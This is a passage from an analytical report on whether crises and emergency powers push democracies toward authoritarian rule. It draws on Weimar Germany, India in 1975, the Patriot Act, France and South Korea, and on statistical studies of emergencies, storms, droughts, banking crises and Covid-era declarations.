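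The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple way to see what the preparation was worth. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an eavesdropper can record messages before the switch and read some of them while they still need to be secret. If *x* is 10, *y* is 8 and *z* is 15, messages sent between years 5 and 8 will still be sensitive when the old encryption fails. If AI brings *z* down to 4, an eavesdropper can read everything recorded in the first four years, and for another four years can read new messages from any system that has not switched.

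Having standards ready shortens *y*. NIST took eight years to choose and test them, and a hurried contest in 2027 might well have picked one of the methods that were later broken on a laptop. Because the standards existed, the companies could announce the problem and the remedy together, and the NSA could ask for faster work on a plan it already had. The standards were meant mainly to guard against quantum computers, but they also protect against the new findings because they use different mathematics from the old encryption.

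But a standard protects nobody until people install it, just as a pandemic plan protects nobody until it is carried out. The American government had set 2035 as its goal for the switch. OpenAI and Anthropic, which presumably understood the risk better than most, had planned to finish switching several years from now, and have moved that up to the first half of 2027. Many other organisations have older equipment and fewer engineers. A new standard also cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

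### Harm that never came

The success of these rules is hard to measure, because if nothing goes wrong after a rule is made, the rule may have worked or the danger may never have been real. Fredrickson, writing in 1991, rejected judging Asilomar by the fact that its feared hazards had not appeared, since nobody at the meeting could have known they wouldn't. This is the right way to judge the decision, but it doesn't show what the rules prevented. For K-12 they probably prevented very little, because later evidence suggested that the strain was harmless even without strict precautions.

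The effect of limiting CFCs is easier to estimate because the chemistry can be modelled. NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Nobody can run a similar simulation for blinding lasers, so it is unclear whether armies avoided them because of the ban or because they never wanted them much.

This distorts the comparison between early and late action in both directions. Historians can count the dead on the Titanic but not the people an early rule saved, so early action looks less useful than it is. Supporters of early action can also credit any rule with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. The claim about authoritarian responses is hard to test for the same reason. None of these early rules gave a government much power over ordinary citizens, and no government used one to attack its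 opponents. But to show that the rules spared a country from emergency rule, we would need to know how that country would have reacted to a shock it never had.

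## Political crises that ended in dictatorship and those that did not

Emergency powers become much more dangerous when a government can blame the crisis on its opponents. In 1933, Adolf Hitler blamed the Reichstag fire on the Communists and used it to help set up a dictatorship. Endo notes in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* that many scholars count the abuse of emergency powers among the main causes of the collapse of German democracy. But other democracies survived the Great Depression, and Germany's had survived a nationwide emergency ten years earlier.

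### Germany from 1923 to 1933

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights in an emergency, including free speech and personal liberty. The Reichstag, the German parliament, could demand that he withdraw any decree. The constitution called for a further law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one, partly because President Paul von Hindenburg resisted any limit on his powers, according to *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000).

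The republic's first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 heavily. In 1923 the currency collapsed, French and Belgian troops occupied the industrial Ruhr region, and Hitler attempted a coup in Munich. A nationwide state of emergency lasted from September 1923 to February 1924 and gave executive power first to the defence minister and then to the head of the army. Meanwhile, the Reichstag passed two enabling acts that let the cabinet make laws by decree for a limited period. The historian Stibbe explains that the centrist parties preferred a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms to giving the army full powers. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, Ebert used the article 63 times in 1923 and 1924 and gave the powers back after a short time in every case.

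On July 16, 1930, the Reichstag rejected a budget bill from Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, and Hindenburg, a former general who distrusted democracy, used Article 48 to enact a modified version by decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Brüning had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag and then issued the measures again, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930*. Time's *Hindenburg into Dictator* pointed out that month that Ebert had used the article in response to riots and attempted coups, whereas the country was now at peace. In the election that followed, the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107.

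From then on, chancellors depended more on the president's signature than on a majority in parliament. *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning*, from German History in Documents and Images, calls this arrangement a presidential dictatorship. Hindenburg used Article 48 sixty times in 1932. On July 20, he signed a decree that let Chancellor Franz von Papen dismiss the elected government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. The Prussian ministers challenged this in court, according to the legal journal JUSTICE, but Papen's commissioner kept control of the police.

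Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, four weeks before the Reichstag fire. A decree of February 4 restricted the press and let the police ban political meetings. Hermann Göring, a leading Nazi who now ran the Prussian interior ministry, made the SA, the party's paramilitary force, into auxiliary police. An arsonist set the fire on the night of February 27. The government blamed a Communist uprising, although the Communists had planned none, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Reichstag Fire*. President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree the next day.

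Raithel and Strenge compared this decree with earlier ones and found that much of it was not new. Its first paragraph suspended the seven rights "until further notice" in the same wording as more than a dozen decrees that Ebert had signed by 1921. Most of its penalties came from the emergency of 1923. The main novelty was a paragraph that let the national government take over the powers of any state government it judged to be failing to keep order. The decree was milder than its predecessors in one respect, as it did not provide for special courts. The newspaper Frankfurter Zeitung took this as a sign that independent judges would still check the police, but the government set up special courts three weeks later.

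The familiar form of the Reichstag Fire Decree made it look legal, but the government then ignored its limits. Officials used it against church groups and opponents of vaccination, although its preamble mentioned only Communist violence. The suspension of rights was meant to be temporary but lasted until 1945. Police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats, but the Nazis still won only 43.9% of the vote on March 5, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Reichstag Fire Decree*. They needed the votes of the conservative Nationalists for a majority.

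The Enabling Act of March 23 let the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years, even laws that broke the constitution. To pass, it needed two-thirds of the deputies present and two-thirds of those present in favor. The government had used the Fire Decree to cancel the seats of all 81 Communists. The act passed by 444 votes to 94 while armed SA and SS men surrounded the building (Anne Frank House, *The Enabling Act*).

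The Enabling Act would have passed even if the Communist seats had not been cancelled and every Communist and absent deputy had voted against it. The Reichstag had 647 seats, according to EBSCO's *Enabling Act of 1933*, so two-thirds of the whole house was 432. But the Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party cast about 90 of the votes in favour. Had they voted no, the act would have fallen just short, even without the Communists in the chamber. The Centre Party's leaders doubted that they could block it, and Hitler promised to respect the Catholic Church. Once the act was in force, the cabinet passed 986 laws and the Reichstag seven, by the Bundestag's count in *National Socialism*.

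The emergency rules helped Hitler in three ways. Rule by decree let a small circle around Hindenburg appoint a chancellor who had no majority. Papen's decree made it easier for the Nazis to take control of the Prussian police, and the Fire Decree let them arrest opponents without charge and take over the other states. Hitler also valued legality. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, quotes the diary of his propaganda chief, Joseph Goebbels, who rejoiced after the Enabling Act vote that the Nazis now ruled under the constitution too.

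Weimar Germany's emergency rules did not create the wish to end democracy. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half of the seats, so parties loyal to the republic could no longer form a majority. Many of the conservatives who brought Hitler to power also wanted an authoritarian state. The Reichstag fire probably mattered least, since Hitler already controlled much of the police and had begun to restrict his opponents. The emergency decree of 1923 used nearly the same legal wording and gave the army a larger role, in a crisis at least as frightening. The republic survived that crisis because the president and the main parties wanted to keep it. The comparison is imperfect because the economy recovered in 1924 but not in 1930.

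### Democracies that survived the same depression

In *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* (2020), the political scientists Cornell, Møller and Skaaning examined every country that was democratic at some point between the world wars. They consulted historians' work on each country because existing datasets disagreed about which ones were democratic. They counted a country as democratic if parties competed for power in genuine elections, even if the elections were not entirely fair. In an earlier article, *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (2017), they identified 44 separate periods of democracy, of which 27 ended in breakdown before 1939.

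Fifteen of 29 periods of democracy lasted in Europe and the former British settler colonies, compared with only 2 of 15 in Latin America and Japan. The study then sorted the European and settler countries by whether they had at least ten years of competitive elections before the First World War.

| Democracy before the First World War | Survived | Broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 12 | 0 |
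| Less than ten years | 3 | 12 |

The three younger democracies that survived were Sweden, Finland and Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia's democracy lasted until Hitler took the country's border regions in October 1938. Ireland became independent only in 1922, but it is in the first row because Irish voters had elected members of the British parliament before then. Moving it to the second row would barely change the pattern.

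In the researchers' statistical analysis, the severity of a country's economic crisis was not strongly associated with its risk of democratic breakdown, although they accept that the depression may have contributed in Germany. Six of the 14 breakdowns in Europe, including those in Italy in 1922 and Poland in 1926, came before the stock market crash of October 1929, so the depression could not have caused them.

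Cornell and colleagues give two main reasons why some democracies survived. The first is democratic experience. In *Old democracies cope better with severe crisis than newer ones* (2020), Agnes Cornell explains that people in older democracies did not call for a strongman when the crisis came, because voters and politicians were used to settling conflicts through elections. The second is a strong associational landscape, their term for well-organised parties together with an active civil society of unions, clubs, churches and similar groups. These organisations carried people's complaints to politicians and calmed some of their anger.

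On January 30, 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor of Germany, three of Denmark's four main parties signed an agreement on how to fight the depression. Voters could see that parliament was able to act, and the Danish Nazis won only 1.9% of the vote in 1939. In Belgium, a fascist-inspired Catholic party did well in the 1936 election. When its leader, Léon Degrelle, stood in a by-election the next year, parties from the Communists to the main Catholic party all backed the same opponent, and Degrelle lost badly. German conservatives had instead allied with Hitler.

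Some countries that stayed democratic also used coercive measures. Finland passed anti-communist laws in 1930 and violently suppressed a radical right-wing movement soon afterwards. Britain declared a state of emergency during the general strike of 1926. Emergency powers alone therefore can't explain why other countries did not stay democratic.

The explanation has weak points. Germany, Austria and northern Italy also had many clubs and associations, and the authors concede that these may have helped anti-democratic movements to organise. Democratic experience also tended to go with wealth, a settled national identity and a weaker landowning aristocracy, so it may partly reflect those advantages. Uruguay had competitive elections before the First World War but lost its democracy in 1933. It had strong parties but a weak civil society, and democracy returned after the economic crisis ended.

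The survival of all twelve old democracies shows that they were much safer than new ones, but it doesn't show that they were safe. If each had faced a 22% risk of breakdown, all twelve would still have survived about one time in twenty.

### Four later emergencies

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, faced large protests in June 1975 when a court found her guilty of breaking election rules, putting her seat in parliament at risk. On June 25 the president declared an emergency at her request. Police detained more than 100,000 people without trial, censors vetted newspapers, and parliament postponed the election due in 1976. The government also ran a mass sterilisation campaign that often relied on pressure or force. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment while the emergency lasted. Parliament also amended the constitution to stop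 courts from reviewing declarations of emergency.

Gandhi then called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win it, and lost. The new government ended the detentions and censorship. In 1978 it amended the constitution again, restoring judicial review and replacing "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency. The ratchet effect that Higgs describes mostly did not occur here, since the law afterwards was stricter about declaring emergencies than it had been before.

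The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001. The Senate approved it 98 to 1. The act made it easier for the government to search homes, monitor communications and collect business records. Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

One of the provisions that kept an expiry date let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that almost every American's telephone records were relevant, so the National Security Agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls in bulk. The public did not know the extent of this until the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. An official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an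 appeal court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. A new law that year left the records with the telephone companies, which had to hand over particular ones when the secret court approved. Congress let the underlying power lapse in 2020.

Other powers lasted. A 2008 law allows the government to intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages they receive from Americans. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The prison at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, which opened in 2002, was still holding men without trial more than two decades later. As with the camps of the Second World War, most American voters had little to fear from it. Elections took place on schedule, and the opposition won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008.

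On November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night. It let officials search homes and confine people to a particular town without a judge's approval. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches, and officials put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before a climate conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on November 1, 2017.

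A French law signed two days before the state of emergency ended kept milder versions of some of its powers. Officials could still close mosques, create security zones and order a suspect to stay within a town and report to the police, but they now needed a judge's approval to search a home. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them, and made them permanent in 2021. This is a clearer ratchet than India's, because the powers survived by moving into ordinary law. But the emergency did not keep the government in power. France held a presidential election during the emergency, and the candidate of Hollande's party came fifth.

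South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law late on December 3, 2024. He claimed to be protecting the country from "anti-state forces", but there had been no attack. The opposition held a majority in the National Assembly and was blocking much of his programme. The martial law order banned political activity, and soldiers went to seize the buildings of the assembly and the election commission. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff obstructed the troops, and some of the security forces hesitated, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

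The assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. An opposition candidate, Lee Jae-myung, won the election in June. The crisis left no new emergency powers in place, and in February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, a verdict open to appeal.

### When an elected leader is already weakening democracy

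Emergencies do more harm when a leader has already begun to take over the institutions that could stop the leader. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), the full study behind the Israel Democracy Institute's comparison, examines countries that had at least 15 unbroken years of democracy before their decline. Leaders in these countries used formal emergency powers, extraordinary powers that worked the same way under other names, and urgent rhetoric that presented ordinary political aims as necessities.

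Turkey's democracy was in decline long before the failed coup of 2016. President Erdoğan's party, in power since 2002, had already placed loyalists in the police and the prosecution service, put army officers on trial, and tightened its control of the media and the courts. Two years of emergency rule then allowed the government to carry out mass dismissals and remove elected local officials, mainly in Kurdish areas. In Venezuela, a 2000 law let President Hugo Chávez issue 49 decrees with the force of law. After the opposition later won control of parliament, the government invoked emergency powers to harass and sideline opposition members.

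India's later history shows the limits of a better emergency clause. Narendra Modi's government, in office since 2014, has not declared a national emergency like Gandhi's. It has used formal emergency powers against state governments run by the opposition, and in 2019 it combined those powers with a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Dagan and Benvenisty also describe a stream of presidential orders that came close to rule by decree. Hungary's government, by contrast, kept declaring emergencies after 2015.

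These cases qualify the finding about old democracies. Venezuela had held competitive elections for about forty years when Chávez took office, far longer than the ten years that seemed to protect countries in the 1930s. But the threat was different because Chávez won an election and then changed the rules gradually. *Democracy in Trouble*, by Williamson, Akor and Edgell, points out that minimal definitions of democracy, based only on whether elections are competitive, miss most of this process until it is nearly complete.

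Their own study compares five democracies that survived such a leader with similar ones that did not, such as Ecuador with Turkey. In all five survivors, the leaders overestimated their popular support and underestimated the institutions that could check them. Gandhi overestimated her support in 1977, and Yoon underestimated those institutions in 2024. This is not very reassuring, because the democracies' survival depended on their leaders' mistakes. The leaders who succeeded often avoided blame by turning voters against a minority or another supposed enemy.

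### What separates the outcomes

The next national election is a useful test, because it shows whether voters could still remove the government that had declared the emergency.

| Emergency | Next national election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Five days after the Fire Decree, with many opponents under arrest | Hitler's coalition won a narrow majority |
| India, 1975 | March 1977, after the release of opposition leaders | Gandhi lost |
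| United States, 2001 | November 2002, on schedule | The president's party gained seats |
| France, 2015 | Spring 2017, during the emergency | The governing party lost heavily |
| Turkey, 2016 | June 2018, during the emergency, with one presidential candidate in prison | Erdoğan won |
| South Korea, 2024 | June 2025, after the president's removal | The opposition won |

In Germany and Turkey, the government was able to jail its rivals before the vote partly because it already controlled the police and had little to fear from the courts. In India, the courts gave way to the government and many opposition leaders were in prison, but Indira Gandhi released them and accepted her election defeat. Nobody can be sure why she did, but India's recovery depended partly on her decision.

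The legislature mattered most where its members could meet and were willing to refuse. South Korea's assembly stopped martial law because enough members got into the building and members of Yoon's own party joined the vote. The German Reichstag also met in March 1933, but the Catholic parties voted for the Enabling Act. The French parliament met freely and still extended the emergency six times, which suggests a working legislature protects elections better than it protects the rights of suspects. The obedience of the security forces also mattered. Some South Korean soldiers hesitated to carry out their orders, while the SA were eager to carry out theirs.

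These observations don't support a formula. Control of the police, compliant courts, jailed opponents and a leader bent on staying in power tend to occur together, so six cases are too few to tell which of them matters most. Anyone who looks for common features after learning the outcome will also find some that are there by chance.

A handful of cases also can't show how often emergencies destroy democracy. Of the four later emergencies described above, only India's suspended democracy, for 21 months. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around that one-in-four rate would run from under 1% to about 80%. They are not random, because historians remember dramatic emergencies. Dagan and Benvenisty picked only countries that had declined, so their sample can't be used to estimate a rate either.

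Cornell and colleagues come closer to measuring how often crises end democracies because they included every democracy of the period, and 27 of their 44 cases broke down. But those failures occurred over two decades of repeated crises, and some had causes other than a particular shock. No group of similar democracies went through the same years without a crisis, so we can't tell how many would have failed anyway.

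## Cross-country statistics on shocks and democratic decline

To find out how often emergencies lead to democratic decline, researchers need data on years without emergencies as well as years with them. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) compared years with and without a formal state of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They wrote that no earlier study had tested the link between states of emergency and democratic decline.

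### Emergencies in 60 democracies

Lührmann and Rooney took declarations of emergency from two existing sources and measured democratic decline with V-Dem's expert ratings. They counted a decline only where experts thought democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. In their article for Good Authority, they report 54 such cases in about 40 years. Some were sudden, as after a military coup, but in most, elected rulers gradually removed the limits on their own power.

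They then estimated how much more likely a decline was under an emergency, after allowing for economic development, inequality and other things that affect democracy. Without these adjustments, emergencies could seem to harm democracy even if poverty did all the damage, because poor countries might have both more riots and weaker courts.

Lührmann and Rooney estimated the increase in risk at 59% in the 2019 version of their paper and at 75% in the 2020 version. The second abstract doesn't explain the change. Both versions describe the same number of democracies over the same years, so the difference presumably comes from the coding, the controls or the model, and both figures are best treated as approximate. The 2020 version also uses more confident language and omits the earlier comparison of emergencies to a fever.

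How much a 75% increase matters depends on how common decline is. The 60 democracies could have had at most 60 × 43 = 2,580 combined years of democracy, so 54 declines imply a yearly risk of at least about 2% per country. Many of these countries became democratic only partway through the period. If the average country was a democracy for half of it, the risk was about 4%. The table applies both published increases to both baselines.

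| Yearly chance that a decline begins, without an emergency | With an emergency (59% higher) | With an emergency (75% higher) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 6.4% | 7% |

A decline would therefore begin in roughly three to seven of every 100 years spent under emergencies. Even if emergencies caused the whole difference from ordinary years, they would account for only one to three of those declines. The risk adds up over a long emergency. At the higher baseline, the chance of a decline is 30% over five years of emergency, compared with 18% over five ordinary years.

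These are the chances that a decline begins, but declines usually last for years. If the average decline lasts five years, a democracy is in decline during 10–20% of its years. A 75% increase raises that to about 18–35%, so most emergency years would still not be years of decline.

Lührmann and Rooney also report that democracy collapsed in 86% of declines that coincided with an emergency. That is not much higher than the overall rate, since about four in five democracies that enter a serious decline break down.

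### Leaders who already want more power

The main weakness of the study is that leaders who are already eroding democracy may declare emergencies for that purpose. Suppose, as an invented example, that such leaders govern in 100 of every 1,000 years of democracy. A decline begins in 20% of their years and in 2% of other leaders' years, whether or not there is an emergency. They spend 30% of their years under an emergency, and other leaders spend 10%. Declines would then begin in 6.5% of emergency years and about 3.4% of other years, even though emergencies had no effect.

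The example then has 120 emergency years (30 + 90) with 7.8 declines (6 + 1.8), a rate of 6.5%. The other 880 years have 30.2 declines (14 + 16.2), a rate of 3.4%. Decline is 89% more likely under an emergency, a bigger gap than either published estimate, even though emergencies have no effect on decline in this example.

Controls for development and inequality don't solve this problem, because neither measures what a leader wants. It would help to check whether a country's ratings were already falling before the declaration, as Turkey's were before 2016. The shock itself may also cause the decline, since a failed coup can wreck trust between parties even if nobody declares an emergency.

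The bias can also run the other way. In *States of Emergency*, Alemán, Lee and Woods (2023) studied emergencies from 1950 to 2010 and found significantly more of them in dictatorships that hold multiparty elections than in democracies. But those dictatorships had fewer emergencies when the executive was more powerful, and powerful executives were also more likely to set off a further decline. A ruler who dominates the state may not need to declare an emergency. If the same is true of elected leaders such as Narendra Modi, who has never declared a national emergency, some of the worst declines are counted in years without an emergency, which makes emergencies look safer than they are. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

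### Which emergencies do harm

Whether an emergency is associated with democratic decline seems to depend a good deal on its cause. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz sorted emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 by cause. Emergencies over man-made events inside the country were associated with a decline in democracy, while those over natural disasters were not. This fits the history of Germany and Turkey, where the government could blame the crisis on its opponents. It also fits the explanation that governments use emergencies as pretexts, since a government can't invent a flood but can easily call a protest a threat to the nation.

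Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where emergency provisions were well designed. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, similarly found that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. Here too it is unclear which causes which, since a country whose leader has already captured the court will have both a weak court and a declining democracy.

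Natural and man-made emergencies can be hard to separate. Studies of Sri Lanka, for example, found that terrorism escalated in the years after the 2004 tsunami. A government that declares an emergency over a storm may face riots about the relief effort a year later.

### Storms

Leaders can't choose when a storm arrives, so storms avoid much of the problem with declared emergencies. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) studies island countries, where a storm often crosses most of the territory and affects most of the voters. Of the 47 islands in its data, 35 had been through at least one storm since 1950, and 12, including Iceland and Singapore, had not. The main analysis excludes the very largest and smallest islands.

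Their measure of democracy was Polity2, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for mature democracy and combines political competition, the way a country chooses its leaders, and the limits on the executive. The design, known as difference-in-differences, amounts to this:

*score this year = the island's usual level + its own long-term trend + changes common to all islands that year + δ × storm last year + controls for income and trade*

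δ is the change in the score after a storm, controlling for the other terms. Across 1,122 country-years, it was −0.69 points, or about 3.5% of the 20-point scale, with a 95% range of roughly −0.24 to −1.14. The score stayed lower for a few years.

The disaster database behind this estimate lists a storm if it killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a call for international help or a state of emergency. The last criterion means a government's own decision can affect which storms are counted. Rahman and colleagues therefore built a second measure from wind speed, air pressure and the length of each storm's track over land, which governments cannot influence. This measure gave a fall of 4.25%. They describe the result as significant at the 1% level, but their standard error supports only the 5% level.

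An average fall of 0.69 could mean that most islands' scores fell slightly or that a few fell sharply. The raw average is 4.7 both after a storm and otherwise, so the finding depends entirely on the adjustments for each island's level and trend. In the finding's favour, the paper reports no such effect in coastal or landlocked countries, where a storm rarely reaches most of the population.

Rahman and colleagues explain the decline in democracy after storms as a bargain between the government and the public. People may rebel if the government fails to help them after a storm. A government that provides relief removes that reason to rebel and can then tighten its control without much resistance. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for three and a half weeks when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees,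 Trujillo organised prompt relief, and martial law lasted until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.

Foreign disaster aid may help autocrats gain power after storms. In Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, Rahman says that democratic decline was associated with disaster aid but not with general development aid, which donors often tie to democratic reforms. If disaster aid does contribute to the decline, donors could reduce the harm by attaching some conditions to it, although conditions also slow the aid down.

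### Droughts

Droughts seem to have had the opposite effect in sub-Saharan Africa. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) uses the same Polity2 score and covers 955 country-years from 1980 to 2004. It compares each country's rainfall with that country's usual level and trend. When rainfall was 10% lower, income per person fell by about 0.8% that year, and the democracy score rose by 0.15 points the year after.

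The chance that a non-democracy became a democracy, which averaged 3.6% a year, also rose by 1.25 percentage points for each 10% shortfall in rain. A 30% shortfall would more than double the average chance. Madagascar held free elections after a severe drought in 1990, and droughts also preceded free elections in Mali in 1992 and a multiparty constitution in Mozambique in 1994.

Brückner and Ciccone explain this with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. People lose less by protesting when there is little work or harvest to give up. The ruler could promise better policies, but they know the promise will be easy to break once the rains return. Only a change in institutions, such as real elections, will persuade them to stop protesting.

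They tested this by splitting the countries by the size of their farm sector. In the more agricultural half, low rainfall cut incomes and was followed by democratic gains. In the other half, neither effect was statistically significant. They also estimate that a recession raises the chance of a democratic transition by 23.5 percentage points, but this figure is less reliable because it assumes that drought affects politics only through income. Drought also sends young men from villages to cities, where it is easier to organise.

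The two weather studies conflict less than they first appear to. About 73% of the African observations come from countries that were not democracies, and a dictatorship has more room to improve than to get worse. The islands averaged a score of 4.7, well on the democratic side. Storms also bring in relief supplies that the government can distribute to its advantage, while a drought mostly leaves people poorer and angrier.

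The African data also include 255 years in which a country was a democracy, and these bear more directly on the claim that crises make states authoritarian. Democracy broke down in 5.5% of them. Drier years were followed by slightly fewer breakdowns, though the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for an increase of at most about half a percentage point for each 10% shortfall in rain. The estimated effect on coups was close to zero, but much too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase.

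### Terrorism and banking crises

Terrorism ought to be a good test of whether shocks weaken democracy, because attacks are sudden, frightening and easy to blame on an enemy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, warns that politicians often assert a link between terrorism and democratic decline without robust theory or evidence. It proposes that attacks might cause decline through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, or a populist style of politics hostile to democratic competition, and tentatively favours the last two explanations.

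If crises do lasting harm through ordinary laws, a count of declared emergencies would miss much of it. The American and French responses to terrorism fit this view, since their lasting changes were to surveillance and policing law. Terrorism's effect on human rights is also hard to measure, because terrorists choose their targets. A government that tortures prisoners may provoke attacks and then torture more prisoners in response, so a simple correlation between attacks and abuses can't show how much of the abuse the attacks caused.

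The evidence on banking crises is much better. *Going to extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016; first released in 2015) covers 20 rich democracies from 1870 to 2014, with more than 800 elections and over 100 financial crises. According to the VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, far-right parties gained about a third more votes in the five years after a systemic banking crisis. Neither ordinary recessions nor severe economic shocks that started outside the financial system had a similar effect.

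That contrast suggests hardship alone doesn't drive people to the far right. Funke and colleagues think voters are drawn to parties that blame minorities or foreigners, and a banking collapse may leave more people looking for someone to blame than a bad harvest does. But banking crises tend to strike many countries at once, as in the early 1930s and in 2008, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent crises would.

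A rise of a third in vote share also starts from a low base in most countries. A party with 9% of the vote would go to 12%, which may be enough to change a coalition but not to govern alone. Most of these democracies survived the same crises, and Cornell and colleagues found no strong link between the depth of the interwar depression and democratic breakdown.

### The weak, middle and strong versions

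Lührmann and Rooney's result can't confirm the weak claim that crises shift power to the executive, because a state of emergency does that by definition. The weather studies are more useful, since part of the Polity2 score measures limits on the executive. The overall score fell after storms, but limits on rulers became slightly tighter after African droughts. A shock can evidently shift power toward or away from the executive, depending on who held power before and who controls the relief.

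Researchers have hardly tested the middle version, the ratchet effect, with data of this kind. Rahman and colleagues follow the islands for only four years after a storm, and a score that is lower for a few years might still recover completely.

The strong claim, that shocks normally lead to authoritarian rule, fits the data poorly. The highest rate of decline in the table is 7% a year, and that assumes emergencies are to blame for the whole increase. A two-year emergency would add between three and six percentage points to the risk of decline. That is a serious increase and a reason to be careful with emergency powers, but arguing for early action on the ground that a shock will probably end in dictatorship overstates the risk many times over.

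The risk may have risen since 2016, when the data end. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that a record 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming less democratic. If the ordinary yearly risk has doubled to 8%, the same 75% increase would raise it to 14% under an emergency.

None of these samples includes a democracy that suffered a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes, with 15% of the population dead, so applying these rates to such an event would be guesswork.

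## The pandemic: one shock in many countries

Covid-19 killed far fewer people than the catastrophes Bostrom has in mind. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. But the virus reached almost every country within a few months, which makes the pandemic the best available case for comparing how governments handle the same danger.

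Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, liken the pandemic to a natural experiment. By their count, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over the virus by May 10, 2020. Italy was the first, on January 31. In the thirty years from 1985 to 2014, only 137 countries declared a national emergency for any reason.

The comparison has limits. Hardly any country escaped the pandemic, so researchers have no group of unaffected countries from which to estimate how democracy would have fared without it. The danger also varied between countries, since Covid-19 was much deadlier for old people and some governments had weeks more warning than others.

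### Why governments declared emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether the virus or the prospect of extra power better explains which governments declared an emergency. They scored each constitution by what it lets the executive do in an emergency, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare one, in democracies as well as autocracies. In their estimates, governments also became more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose, although Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

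The result also does not prove that governments were greedy for power. Even a well-meaning government would be more likely to use an emergency clause that grants wide powers, because a clause that does not allow it to suspend freedom of movement is not much use against a virus.

Some governments could act without declaring a state of emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions offer few extra powers in an emergency, 79% of those whose leaders had weak decree powers declared one, compared with 41% of those whose leaders had strong decree powers. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. India's government imposed one of the world's toughest lockdowns by executive order, without involving parliament.

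The evidence on press freedom is also weaker than the article's summary suggests. Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded 132 events, such as arrests of journalists and new laws against "fake news", and write that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext. But governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such steps than those that had not. Among autocracies, however, 52% of those whose constitutions offered the government many emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offered few.

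### Violations of democratic standards

In *Pandemic backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) tried to separate abuses from restrictions that a pandemic might justify. They took their standards from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets states suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Lockdowns, school closures and postponed elections therefore did not count as violations in themselves.

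The researchers looked for seven kinds of abuse:

- discrimination
- breaches of rights that no state may ever suspend, such as freedom from torture
- violent enforcement
- emergency measures with no end date
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation about the virus
- restrictions on the media

Research assistants answered 15 questions about each of 144 countries, quarter by quarter. A missing end date could add up to two points to a country's total, and each of the other abuses could add up to three, so the highest possible total was 20. The index is the total divided by 20.

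Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) extended the data to June 2021.

| Quarter | No violations | Minor (0.05–0.15) | Moderate (0.20–0.30) | Major (0.35 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
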